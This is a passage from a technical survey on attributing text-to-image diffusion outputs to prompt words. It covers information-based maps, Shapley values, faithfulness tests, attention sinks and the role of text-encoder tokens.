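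Guidance can distort the comparison, as more recent work on FLUX shows. *DecFlowEdit* (2026) examines an edit that should turn a goat into a horse and leave the cat beside it unchanged. Both prompts mention the cat, so their predictions should nearly agree there. But FlowEdit, the editing method it analyses, gives the two prompts different guidance weights by default. Suppose that at some cell on the cat the unconditional prediction is 0.2 and both prompts predict 0.3. Guidance weights of 2 and 5 turn these into 0.4 and 0.7, a gap of 0.3 caused entirely by the difference in weights. Comparing the predictions without guidance avoids this.

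A comparison at one latent also misses the word's effects at earlier steps, because the latent already contains them. Once the hat has taken shape, removing "hat" may barely change the prediction. A fuller measurement requires comparing predictions at many noise levels and deciding how to weight them.

### From prediction gaps to information

Information theory supplies the weights. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, start from a finished picture $x$, add fresh noise to it at many levels, and measure how much the prompt $y$ helps the network to predict that noise. They index the levels by the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, $\lambda = \ln\frac{\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}$, which is 0 when picture and noise have equal weight. For a network that predicts the noise as well as possible,

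$$\log p(x\mid y) - \log p(x) = \frac12\int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Bigl[\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda)\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda\mid y)\rVert^2\Bigr]\,d\lambda$$

Here $x_\lambda$ is the noisy picture, $\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda)$ and $\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda\mid y)$ are the network's predictions without and with the prompt, and $\mathbb{E}_\epsilon$ averages over noise draws. The left side is the pointwise information, which measures how much more probable the prompt makes this picture. Its average over all pictures and prompts is the mutual information between them. The right side is the drop in denoising error when the network receives the prompt, summed over noise levels.

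A squared error is a sum over the numbers in the picture, so the information splits into one term per number:

$$i_j(x;y) = \frac12\int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Bigl[\bigl(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda)\bigr)_j^2 - \bigl(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda\mid y)\bigr)_j^2\Bigr]\,d\lambda$$

Adding the terms for all the numbers in each cell gives a map, and adding the map's values inside the hat's region mask gives a score for the hat. In Stable Diffusion, the calculation applies to the latent, so "pixel-wise" means cell by cell.

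Kong and colleagues mostly use a smoother version:

$$i^{o}_j(x;y) = \frac12\int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Bigl[\bigl(\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda)-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda\mid y)\bigr)_j^2\Bigr]\,d\lambda$$

This is the squared gap between the two predictions, the same gap that guidance amplifies. It has the same average as the first version because the error of the best possible prediction is uncorrelated with anything the network could compute from its inputs. If it were correlated, the network could use the correlation to improve its prediction. When the square is expanded, the cross term therefore averages to zero, leaving only the squared gap.

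The two versions can disagree about a single picture. Suppose the true noise in a cell is 1.0 and the network predicts 0.6 without the prompt:

| Prediction with the prompt | Fall in squared error | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | −0.33 | 0.09 |

In the second row, the prompt made the prediction worse, so the word fits this part of the picture badly. The squared gap can't show this because it is never negative. It produces cleaner heatmaps, but only the first version shows whether a word counted for or against the hat.

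Neither version traces the run that produced the picture. Both add noise to the finished image, so the method also works on photographs. A high score means that the network strongly associates the word with that part of the picture, given what remains visible at each noise level. Kong and colleagues also leave guidance off, whereas most generated pictures come from guided runs. Real networks predict the noise imperfectly, and because the two errors enter the estimate with opposite signs, it may be too high or too low.

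The formulas need adjusting for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which predict a velocity. With $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ and velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$, two velocity predictions at the same $x_t$ differ by $1/(1-t)$ times the difference between the corresponding noise predictions. Substituting this gives

$$i^{o}_j(x;y) = \int_0^1 \frac{1-t}{t}\;\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Bigl[\bigl(\hat v(x_t)-\hat v(x_t\mid y)\bigr)_j^2\Bigr]\,dt$$

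The weight is 9 at $t=0.1$ and 1/9 at $t=0.9$, so an unweighted average of velocity errors is not an amount of information. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) similarly notes that the usual training error of these models isn't measured in nats, the natural unit of information. *RFMI* (2025) estimates mutual information for this family of generators.

### The information in a single word

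To score one word, Kong and colleagues compare the prompt with and without it. Write $y_*$ for the word and $c$ for the rest of the prompt:

$$i^{o}_j(x;y_*\mid c) = \frac12\int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Bigl[\bigl(\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda\mid c)-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda\mid y_*,c)\bigr)_j^2\Bigr]\,d\lambda$$

This conditional information is what the word adds to the rest of the prompt. One can also compare the network's output given the word alone with its output given no prompt. The two results differ when words overlap in meaning. For a picture captioned with both "turboprop" and "airplane", the word "airplane" alone highlighted the aircraft, but its conditional information was low because "turboprop" already implied an airplane.

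Across pictures, the two measures had a correlation of 0.89 for nouns but only 0.17 for abstract words such as adverbs and prepositions. Most of the conditional scores for abstract words were close to zero. A low conditional score can therefore mean either that the network ignores the word or that other words already supply the same content.

The information estimate can also show which relations a network has learned. One test used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to distinguish a photograph's caption from a version with its parts reordered, by choosing the one with the higher information estimate. This choice was right 84% of the time for "wearing" but only 51% for "to the left of" and 49% for "to the right of", compared with 50% for guessing. In left and right prompts, the order of the objects evidently made no reliable difference to how the network denoised the picture.

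### Information maps and attention maps

Kong and colleagues compared their maps with DAAM's on 6,927 pairs of photographs and captions from COCO. Using 100 noise levels or steps and the best threshold for each method, the overlap with the outlined objects (mIoU) was:

| Method | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Whole picture as the mask | 14.9% |
| Conditional information | 33.2% |
| Attention (DAAM) | 34.9% |
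| Attention, with the information method's noise levels | 42.7% |

Conditional information is slightly worse than attention at outlining objects, but it isn't meant for that. It tends to concentrate on faces, edges and other informative details, and it can highlight an aircraft's vapour trail, which is evidence of an aircraft but not part of it. The last row combines attention and information, but the gain seems to come from collecting attention maps on independently noised copies of the photograph, not from adding information scores to them.

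A more relevant test is whether the maps predict how the picture changes when a word is removed from the caption. The team took 100 captioned photographs, ran a deterministic sampler backwards to find the noise that would reproduce each one, and then generated each again from that noise with a word missing. This usually preserved much of the picture. In one example, removing "bed" from a caption about a woman in a hospital changed almost nothing, presumably because the network generates a bed for a hospital patient anyway. The attention map still highlighted the bed, while the conditional information was low.

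Across the test, Kong and colleagues report these correlations with the size of the change:

| | Conditional information | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Between pictures | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Between pixels of one picture | 0.27 | 0.21 |

They describe information as a much better predictor between pictures, but its correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation. Low information reliably meant a small change, while high information sometimes meant a local change and sometimes a completely rearranged picture, which neither kind of map predicted well. The fixed-latent comparison therefore avoids the instability of regeneration but cannot predict it.

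### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

A single score per word doesn't show how words work together. Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, divide the information that two words $y_1$ and $y_2$ provide about each pixel into four parts:

$$i(y_1,y_2;x) = r + u_1 + u_2 + s$$

The redundant part $r$ is what both words provide, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what each provides without the other, and the synergy $s$ is what they provide only in combination. Their examples come from Stable Diffusion 2.1:

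- *Redundant:* for a prompt containing "bed" and "mattress", the redundancy map covers the bed.
- *Unique:* for "hair dryer and toothbrush", the generator drew a mixture of the two, and the map of what "toothbrush" uniquely provides picks out the bristles.
- *Synergistic:* "bat" has high synergy with "baseball", which tells the network to draw sports equipment and not an animal.

When a prompt about a coworker suspected of being a mole produced a picture of the animal, the synergy between "mole" and "coworker" was low. This is consistent with the network failing to combine the words.

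The calculation first estimates the information in each word and in the pair, using Kong and colleagues' method. It then needs a definition of redundancy, for which Zawar and colleagues use

$$r = \min_i\bigl[h_i\bigr] - \min_i\bigl[h_i - i(y_i;x)\bigr], \qquad h_i = -\log p(y_i)$$

The surprisal $h_i$ is high for rare words, and the language model BERT supplies the probability $p(y_i)$. The unique part is $u_i = i(y_i;x) - r$, and the pair's remaining information is synergy.

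This definition makes the maps depend on how common the words are. Suppose that at one pixel word A provides 0.10 bits, word B provides 0.04 and the pair provides 0.15. Let one word have a surprisal of 8 bits and the other 5:

| Rarer word | Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.10 | 0 | −0.06 | 0.11 |

The generator's predictions are the same in both rows. The words' information at the pixel is typically a small fraction of a bit. Whenever their surprisals differ by more than that information, the redundancy equals the information from the more common word alone. The map can then cover an object that only one of the words describes. This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that high redundancy shows when the network confuses two similar things, such as a cat and an elephant.

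Zawar and colleagues also report that redundancy maps showed shared regions where attention and ordinary information maps were nearly blank. But they built the comparison maps by keeping only values more than 1.5 standard deviations above each word's average and then taking the overlap, which would leave most maps nearly blank.

The removal experiments are more persuasive. For a prompt that mentioned a laptop and a mouse, "mouse" had high redundancy and little unique information. Removing it from the prompt barely changed the picture, as those measures predicted, while removing "laptop" changed it drastically. Several other examples follow the same pattern, but the paper doesn't report how often the prediction fails.

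### Groups of words and the Shapley value

Redundancy is a problem for any method that removes one word at a time. Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2023), in *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, studied which words cause Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw mostly men. They generated many pictures per prompt and measured the share of women, so it didn't matter if the layout changed. Because deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical prompt, they had BERT fill the gap with other words. For "a respected doctor at the hospital", the shares were:

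| Word replaced | Share of women |
|---|---|
| None | 0.160 |
| "doctor" | 0.533 |
| "respected" | 0.267 |
| "at" | 0.200 |
| "the" | 0.200 |
| "a" | 0.133 |
| "hospital" | 0.000 |

Replacing "doctor" clearly has the largest effect. But part of the rise may come from the replacements, since one of them was "nurse", which the same study links with women. The shares after replacement are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests small samples, so the differences for "a", "at" and "the" are probably noise.

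For the prompt "the ceo of a fortune 500 company", every picture showed a man, and replacing any single word changed nothing because the remaining words were enough to produce men. Replacing one word at a time can therefore miss a word's influence. When Lin and colleagues also replaced pairs of words, "ceo" and "company" had the largest effects.

Their score is a shortened form of the Shapley value, the averaging rule from which AttnLRP derives its equal split of products. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ words and $v(S)$ the result when only the words in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

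$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

This is the average change from adding the word, taken over every order in which the words could arrive. The values always sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so they satisfy completeness. Consider two words and a result that is either 0 or 1:

| | Change when one word is removed | Shapley value of each word |
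|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both words are needed | 1 | 0.5 |

Removal gives scores that total 0 in one case and 2 in the other, although the result is 1 in both. The Shapley values correctly total 1 each time, but they are also identical across the two cases, so they can't show whether the words duplicate or complement each other. DiffusionPID tries to recover that distinction.

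The number of subsets to test doubles with each added word, from 64 for a six-word prompt to more than a million for a twenty-word prompt. Lin and colleagues' version, which stops at pairs, needs only 21 modified prompts for six words, but its scores may not sum to the total.

The value function for one region of one picture could be the target score computed from the prediction at a fixed latent. A six-word prompt would then need 64 network calls at each noise level, or 3,200 for 50 levels, which is 32 times as many as a guided run of 50 steps. The calls are independent, however, and can run in parallel. Recent Shapley methods mostly address other problems. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) divides credit among contributors to the training data. *TokenShapley* (2025) scores tokens for language models, but it relies on exact token matches, which have no clear equivalent in pictures.

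### Masking the noisy picture

Another approach withholds parts of the latent instead of the prompt. *Explaining Generative Diffusion Models via Visual Analysis for Interpretable Decision-Making Process* (Park, Ju and Lee, 2024) introduced DF-RISE, which masks the noisy latent by setting random cells to zero, then runs the U-Net again. It weights each mask by the structural similarity between the new prediction and the original. Summing many weighted masks gives high values to cells that preserve the prediction when kept.

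For a picture of an astronaut on a horse, the maps first highlighted the heads and then spread to the bodies and background. Each map covers the whole prediction at a single step and doesn't involve the prompt. However, restricting the similarity score to a mask of the hat would show which parts of the noisy picture the hat depended on at that step.

In a deletion test that removed the highest-scoring pixels first, DF-RISE scored 0.80 and random removal scored 0.66. The paper's caption and column headings contradict each other on whether higher is better, but higher is probably better because the score measures distance from the original picture. As with the starting noise, zeros are a poor stand-in for missing input, and the zeros themselves may cause some of the change.

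## Testing whether a map is faithful

Removing an input can also test a map from another method. If relevance propagation gives "red" the highest score for a hat, removing "red" should alter the hat more than removing a low-scoring word does. A map is faithful to the extent that its scores match the effects of such changes. Removal is the most direct test, but other checks take less computation or catch faults that removal misses.

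### Do the scores add up?

The quickest check is to add up the scores and compare the total with the target score, or with its change from the baseline if the method uses one. If the target score for the hat is 10 but the scores for the prompt, starting noise, step numbers and biases total only 7, the method has lost 30% of the relevance, and the missing part could belong to any input. Rescaling the scores to total 100% hides this loss, so the check has to come first.

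A method that gave all 10 to the word "a" would pass this check, so passing is little evidence that the individual scores are right. Sarpong and Commey call the check trivial for methods that satisfy completeness by design, though it can still catch programming errors and integrals approximated with too few points. The check is uninformative for attention maps, because the weights at each position sum to 1 whatever the target score is.

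### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

Replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers should change a map of how the network uses its inputs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test. One can randomise all the weights at once, randomise them layer by layer until every layer is random, or randomise only a single layer. A method fails if its maps stay similar even when every layer is random. *Playing the network backward* explains that such a method is responding to edges and textures in the input.

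Partial failures also occur. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, compared two methods on 40 photographs. After the researchers randomised the final classifier and the last block of features, Grad-CAM's maps had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the originals. The correlation was still 0.81 for maps from SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input. The SmoothGrad maps changed substantially only when the researchers randomised earlier layers too.

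Some versions of LRP do badly on this test. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied a range of propagation methods to networks that label photographs. Most of the maps barely depended on the later layers. With a rule that passes back only positive contributions, the map for "Persian cat" was almost identical to the map for "King Charles spaniel" in the same photograph.

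The cause is repeated averaging. Suppose each layer has two units, A and B. Going backwards, A sends 70% of its relevance to A in the layer below and 30% to B, while B sends 40% to A and 60% to B. After five layers, A holds 57.2% of the relevance if it all started on A, and 57.0% if it all started on B. Each layer shrinks the difference to 0.3 of its previous size, so the starting point soon has little effect on the result.

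The basic rule doesn't have this problem because it keeps negative scores, which can prevent it. The gamma rule moves towards the positive-only rule as $\gamma$ grows, so a setting that makes maps less noisy may also make them less specific. For an image generator, a quick test is to start the relevance from the hat and then from the face, with everything else unchanged. If the words get the same shares both times, removing a word would show whether they matter equally to both regions or the rule has averaged away the difference.

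Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using randomisation to rank methods. A map of pure noise gets an excellent score because it changes completely every time, but a faithful map should often keep part of its structure. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake is irrelevant whatever the layers above do. Skip connections also carry activations past a randomised layer, so the output may change little. In tests that blurred parts of the image, several versions of LRP were clearly more faithful than gradient methods that had done better under randomisation.

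This is a good reason not to use the test to rank methods, but it doesn't explain the cat and the spaniel, because nobody had randomised that network. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses randomisation as one of several diagnostics and finds that its own variant of LRP barely responds to randomising the last three layers.

In a diffusion generator, the comparison between the original and randomised networks should use latents saved from the original run. Otherwise, the randomised network would produce a different picture, and almost any map would change with it. Even with saved latents, the part of the latent that bypasses the network keeps its relevance, so the comparison should use the prompt's scores.

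### Does removing the top-scored inputs matter most?

A removal test needs a control, because removing anything may change the picture. *AnswerMap* (2026) provides one for models that answer questions about images. It deletes the region that a map highlights, repeats the question, and checks whether the answer changes more often than it does when random regions of the same size are deleted.

The same design works for prompts. The figures in this table are invented. They show the average change in pixel values, between 0 and 1, after removing two words from "a woman in a red hat at the races" and keeping the seed:

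| Words removed (invented data) | Change inside the hat | Change outside the hat |
|---|---|---|
| Top two in map A: "red", "hat" | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Top two in map B: "at", "the" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Two random words, average of 20 draws | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Map A passes because its top words change the hat more than twice as much as random words do. Map B fails because its top words do no better than random ones. The spread of the random draws matters as well as their average, since a result of 0.24 would be unremarkable if single random pairs ranged from 0.02 to 0.30. Random words are also an easy control when half the prompt is articles and prepositions. Comparing "red" and "hat" with "woman" and "races" would be a harder test.

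Rankings don't test the size of the scores. Sarpong and Commey describe a stricter measure, infidelity, which for removals amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i - \bigl(T - T_{-S}\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $S$ is a set of removed inputs, $\phi_i$ is the score of input $i$, $T$ is the original target score and $T_{-S}$ is the target score after removal. If "red" scores 4 and "hat" scores 3, removing both should lower the target score by 7. If it falls by only 5, the squared error is 4. The infidelity is the average squared error over many sets, and lower is better.

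A good map can fail this test if two words supply the same content, because removing one leaves the other in place. The test can also make a bad map look good if the picture is damaged only because an input with a part missing is unusual. ROAR avoids the second problem by training a new network on data with the top-scored features removed, but this would take an extremely large amount of compute for a large image generator.

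### Does the change stay inside the mask?

The last column of the invented table shows whether an effect is specific to the region. Removing map A's top words changes the hat six times as much as the rest of the picture, while removing map B's top words changes both equally.

A change outside the mask doesn't by itself show that the scores are wrong. "Red" might colour the woman's lips as well as her hat, and a map for the hat doesn't cover her lips. A fairer check uses two maps, one for the hat and one for the background. If "red" contributes 4 to the hat's target score and 0.5 to the background's, removing it should lower the hat's score much more. If removing the word shifts the layout too far, the test can use predictions at a fixed latent instead.

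### Is the map stable?

To test whether the method is stable, researchers repeat only the random parts of the attribution, such as the noise draws used as baselines, on the same picture. A new seed would produce a new picture, whose map may legitimately differ. If "red" scores 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0, the result is stable. If the scores are 4, −1 and 7, a single run is useless and even the average needs many more draws. Repeating the analysis on pictures from many seeds shows whether "red" usually contributes to hats.

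Changing the baseline changes the comparison, so the attributions should change somewhat, and the change can be large. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which integrated gradients gave most features opposite signs from a zero baseline and from a mean baseline. They consider this a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as independent of it. If a word's contribution is positive against the null prompt and negative against a zero baseline, both results belong in the report.

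A bad method can easily pass the stability test. For example, a map that always highlights the centre of the picture is perfectly stable, but it fails the randomisation test. Maps of pure noise give the opposite result on both tests.

### Why matching an outline is not enough

Many of the maps described earlier were scored on how well they matched an object's outline. These scores measure plausibility, meaning agreement with what a person expects. Xiao and Legrady say that attention maps are not ground-truth object masks but consider them useful for inspection.

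A map for "hat" can outline the hat perfectly even if the network drew the hat because the prompt mentions the races. A faithful map can also miss an object's outline if the network relied on only part of the object or on its surroundings. The two measures gave different rankings in *FedXCrop*, where SmoothGrad's maps pointed to diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM's, but SmoothGrad was the method that partly failed the randomisation test.

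A shortcut planted in the training data can show what a network relied on, which outlines drawn by people can't. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text classifiers in which researchers add an artificial cue to the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. For a generator, one could fine-tune the network so that a made-up word always produces a blue hat. A faithful method should then attribute the hat's blue color to that word.

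### The missing frog

The difference between locating an object and measuring influence is clearest when the object never appears. In *Attend-and-Excite*, Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) studied prompts for which Stable Diffusion leaves out something the prompt asks for. One prompt named a cat and a frog, but the picture had no frog. The attention map for "cat" fell on the cat, while the map for "frog" still showed high attention in places that had nothing to do with a frog.

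Chefer and colleagues conclude that attention maps are misleading in such cases and can't serve as explanations. Their remedy adjusts the latent during the first half of the run. At each step it finds the named object whose strongest attention is weakest, and moves the latent to raise it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max_s\Bigl(1 - \max_i A_{is}\Bigr), \qquad z_t' = z_t - \alpha_t\nabla_{z_t}\mathcal{L}$$

where $A_{is}$ is the smoothed attention that position $i$ pays to object word $s$, and $\alpha_t$ is the step size. If the highest value is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "frog", the loss is 0.8 and the update works on "frog". With this method the frog appeared, and each map settled on its own animal. Chefer and colleagues then describe the maps as faithful.

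In this usage, a "faithful" map is one that finds the object. But the original frog map may accurately show which positions attended to "frog", even though that attention had no visible effect. The softmax gives every token some weight at every position, so the map for "frog" must have a highest point somewhere. The word's value vector may have added little there, or later steps may have overridden it. If so, the mistake is to treat the map as evidence of a frog.

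Two other studies of missing objects make this reading plausible. In an example from *A-STAR* (2023), "umbrella" received attention at the first step but hardly any by the end, and the picture contained no umbrella. A map averaged over all steps would include that early attention even though its effect didn't last. *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (2024) compared three possible causes of missing objects: weak attention, widely spread attention, and overlap between the maps of different objects. Overlap was highly predictive of missing objects, as in Tang and colleagues' tests with pairs of nouns. Maps can therefore carry information about a failure even when one of the objects is missing from the picture.

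Removing "frog" at a fixed latent would help decide between the readings. If the bright area changes, the word had an effect that viewers didn't recognise as a frog. Chefer and colleagues mention that a patch may take in just enough of a word to produce a silhouette resembling part of an animal. If nothing changes, the attention had no effect at that step, and it would be wrong to read the map as a measure of influence. The tidy maps after the remedy don't show which reading is right, because the method adjusts the latent specifically to improve those maps.

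### Suppressing the most-attended tokens

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested the link between attention and effect on a larger scale, using 553 prompts. For each head and denoising step in Stable Diffusion 3, they averaged the attention each token received from all the others and identified the token with the highest average as the attention sink. In layer 12, a middle layer, the sink received about 9.5% of all attention. They then blocked attention to the sink and generated each picture again from the same seed.

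Text alignment was measured with CLIP, which compares the picture with the whole prompt, and changes below 0.002 were treated as negligible. HPS-v2 is a network trained to predict human preferences. LPIPS measures the visible difference from the original picture.

| Tokens blocked | Change in text alignment | Change in preference score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top one per head, layer 12 | −0.0005 | +0.0003 | 0.189 |
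| Top one per head, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | +0.0001 | 0.242 |
| Top five per head, layer 12 | +0.0011 | −0.0020 | 0.314 |

Text alignment hardly changed, but the pictures were visibly different. As a control, Wu and Summa installed their code without blocking anything, and every pixel matched the original.

A separate test on 64 prompts compared sinks with random tokens, this time blocking the same tokens in every head of layer 12. Blocking the top sink gave an LPIPS of 0.347, more than six times the 0.053 for a random token. With five tokens blocked, the figures were 0.436 and 0.104, a ratio of about four. Blocking sinks therefore changes the picture more than blocking random tokens does, even though the pictures still match their prompts about as well as before.

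Part of the gap may arise because the test compares text tokens with picture tokens. Nearly all the sinks were text tokens, though Wu and Summa didn't establish whether they were words, padding or template tokens. Most tokens in the joint sequence are picture patches, so a random choice would usually be a patch. In another experiment, blocking only text sinks gave an LPIPS of 0.160, compared with 0.037 for blocking only picture sinks. Random text tokens would be a stricter control.

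Whether a sink influences the picture therefore depends on which outcome is measured. Sinks affect the picture's exact appearance, but the experiment found no effect on text alignment as measured by CLIP. Blocking one sink made no clear difference to predicted human preference, but blocking 10 or 50 lowered the score more than blocking the same number of random tokens.

"Text alignment" covers several outcomes. Chefer and colleagues point out that CLIP can give a picture of a cat a high score for "a cat and a dog", so an unchanged score doesn't guarantee that every object is still there. Wu and Summa partly addressed this by using a model that answers questions about the picture, and again found no effect. Neither measure would detect that a hat had moved from one side of the picture to the other.

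A faithfulness test should measure the same quantity that the attribution divides among the inputs. If the attribution scores explain the target score for the hat, the test should record how that target score changes. Neither a large LPIPS for the whole picture nor a steady CLIP score would show whether the attribution scores were right.

### Sinks in different kinds of generator

Li, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) show in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* that where attention sinks form also depends on the type of generator. They compared two diffusion transformers, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, with Infinity-2B, which builds a picture from coarse to fine by predicting tokens in sequence. In Infinity-2B, the first token was the strongest sink in 38% of attention heads and among the top five in all of them. In the diffusion models,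 the first position was the strongest sink in less than 1% of heads, and sinks tended to lie within the text, at the boundary between text and picture, or in a corner of the picture.

Removing these tokens had very different consequences. GenEval uses short prompts to test whether a picture contains the right objects with the right colours, numbers and positions:

| Model and removal | GenEval score before | GenEval score after |
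|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, three sink positions, whole run | 67.14 | 64.81 |
| Infinity-2B, first token, from the start | 64.56 | 11.37 |
| Infinity-2B, first token, from the fourth scale on | 64.56 | 62.90 |

Infinity-2B's first token represents the whole picture at the coarsest scale, so removing it at the start takes away much more than an attention sink (a token where attention collects). Li and colleagues warn that many sinks have structural roles like this, and they don't attribute the score changes to sink behaviour alone.

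The FLUX.1 result qualifies the finding on Stable Diffusion 3. Wu and Summa used GenEval's prompts but not its scoring, whereas Li and colleagues used the official score, which fell by 2.3 points. In the same run, a second alignment score and a preference score rose slightly. The two studies used different models and removals, so they don't contradict each other, but a finer test of content may detect losses that CLIP misses.

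Li and colleagues also removed whole attention heads from Z-Image. Removing the 50 heads with the strongest sinks lowered the average of four scores by 2.36%, compared with 1.84% for 50 random heads and 1.60% for the 50 with the weakest sinks. This order is consistent with sink heads mattering more, but the differences are small, and most of the drop occurs whichever 50 heads are removed.

### What to report

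Because so many results depend on choices like these, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Applied to a hat in a generated picture, it would ask for the following:

| Item | What to state for the hat |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The generator and the formula for the target score |
| 2. Units and display | Words, tokens or patches; any rescaling, thresholds or removal of signs |
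| 3. Baseline | Null prompt, zeros or other noise draws |
| 4. Meaning of "absent" | Whether a missing word is deleted, blanked or replaced |
| 5. Path or sampling | The path and number of points, or which groups of words were removed |
| 6. Guarantees | Properties such as completeness that hold, and those that don't |
| 7. Approximation | Sample sizes, seeds and uncertainty |
| 8. Sanity check | The result of randomising the weights or the training labels |
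| 9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Those likely to apply, such as words with overlapping meanings |

One measure of faithfulness may not be enough for item 9. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that different measures often give conflicting results, and that the method ranked highest by one can rank last by another. They recommend using several measures and reporting any conflicting results.

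The checklist was designed for models that make a single prediction, so a study of a generator should report more. Under item 1, it should give the region mask, the sampler, the guidance weight, and whether the scores explain one step or the whole run. The survey lists the rule for passing relevance backwards as one of five choices that define an attribution method, but the checklist omits it. A study that uses LRP should therefore also give its rule for each type of layer, including how it divides relevance between the factors of a product and how it handles the softmax, since those choices alone can reverse the ranking of two words.

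## What the maps show about the use of conditioning signals

Researchers also use attention maps and removal tests to study which parts of a prompt matter to the generator, when they take effect, and by what route. Some findings rest only on attention weights, while others rest on interventions, in which researchers change one part of the computation and generate the picture again. None comes from relevance propagation, but several affect how to interpret its scores.

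### Where a word's meaning sits

T5, the language model that encodes prompts for FLUX, splits "pelican" into the tokens "pe", "lic" and "an". To test what each token carries, *Follow the Flow* encodes the full prompt, keeps one token's vector, replaces all the others with vectors from an encoded sequence of padding, and generates a picture. Of the three vectors, only the one for "lic" produces a pelican.

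The main experiment used FLUX schnell, a fast version of FLUX, and tested 3,891 items (nouns, names and adjectives) from 1,053 prompts. A vision-language model judged whether each picture showed the item. For 89% of items, at least one token was enough on its own to produce it. For example, when the item is the phrase "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" is enough to produce the bridge. In items with two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens failed to produce the item alone.

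The other tokens seem mostly redundant. When the team replaced them with padding in 339 prompts, at least 98% of the pictures that had matched their prompts still did. The failure rate fell from 16.5% to 13.0%, a net gain of only 12 prompts, which the paper describes as a 21% improvement.

A word's score should therefore be the sum of its tokens' scores, not their mean. Suppose "pe", "lic" and "an" score 0.2, 4.0 and −0.2. The sum is 4.0, but the mean is 1.3, which would rank "pelican" below a one-token word with a score of 2. Scores should also be summed across fixed phrases. A low score for "Bridge" wouldn't show that the word had no influence, because the encoder may have moved its meaning into "Gate". The experiment doesn't show how a word's score should be divided among its tokens, though. "lic" can produce a pelican on its own, but it may not supply the whole pelican when "pe" and "an"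 are present.

The vector for one item less often carries the meaning of a separate item. In "a green dog", the vector for "dog" contains no visible trace of green. Across 15,950 pairs of items, one item's vector produced the other item in 10.7% of cases. A score for "hat" in "a red hat" is therefore probably about the hat, at least in FLUX.

The exceptions can mislead attribution. In "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" alone produces a pool table, so an attribution that stops at the encoded tokens would credit "pool" with an effect of "table". The team tested 110 prompts with ambiguous words and found that replacing the ambiguous word's vector with one encoded without the misleading context cut the rate of wrong meanings in FLUX schnell from 94% to 14%. Most of these errors therefore arise in the text encoder.

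Other encoders distribute meaning differently. With SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, no single token was enough for 55% of items. Pictures generated from the end-of-text marker alone matched 62% of prompts, compared with 73% for the full prompt. The test puts CLIP at a disadvantage, because isolating a word means replacing the marker that holds most of the information. Still, the results suggest that every word in a CLIP-encoded prompt could get a modest score while the end marker gets a large one, as happened in the noise-predicting version of the B-cos generator.

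Padding can carry information too. *Padding Tone* (2025) generated pictures from only the padding vectors of an encoded prompt, and these matched the prompt much better than pictures made from clean padding did. For "two dogs writing poetry", the padding supplied several visual features but not the writing. Masking the padding so that only words receive a score may therefore discard part of the prompt's contribution. It's safer to report the padding's total score separately.

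### Template tokens in newer generators

Recent generators such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image use a chat model as the text encoder. The software wraps each prompt in a fixed template that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Qwen-Image's diffusion transformer receives the prompt followed by five tokens from this template.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, measured how much attention picture patches pay to these tokens. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who compared FLUX.1 with Infinity-2B.) The last column compares an average template token with an average prompt token:

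| Generator and prompts | Prompt tokens | Template tokens | Template's share of attention to text | Attention per token, template against prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, short prompts | 7.9 | 5 | 76% | 6.4 times |
| Qwen-Image, long prompts | 82.1 | 5 | 29% | 7.2 times |
| FLUX.2, short prompts | 8.1 | 33 | 92% | 3.3 times |

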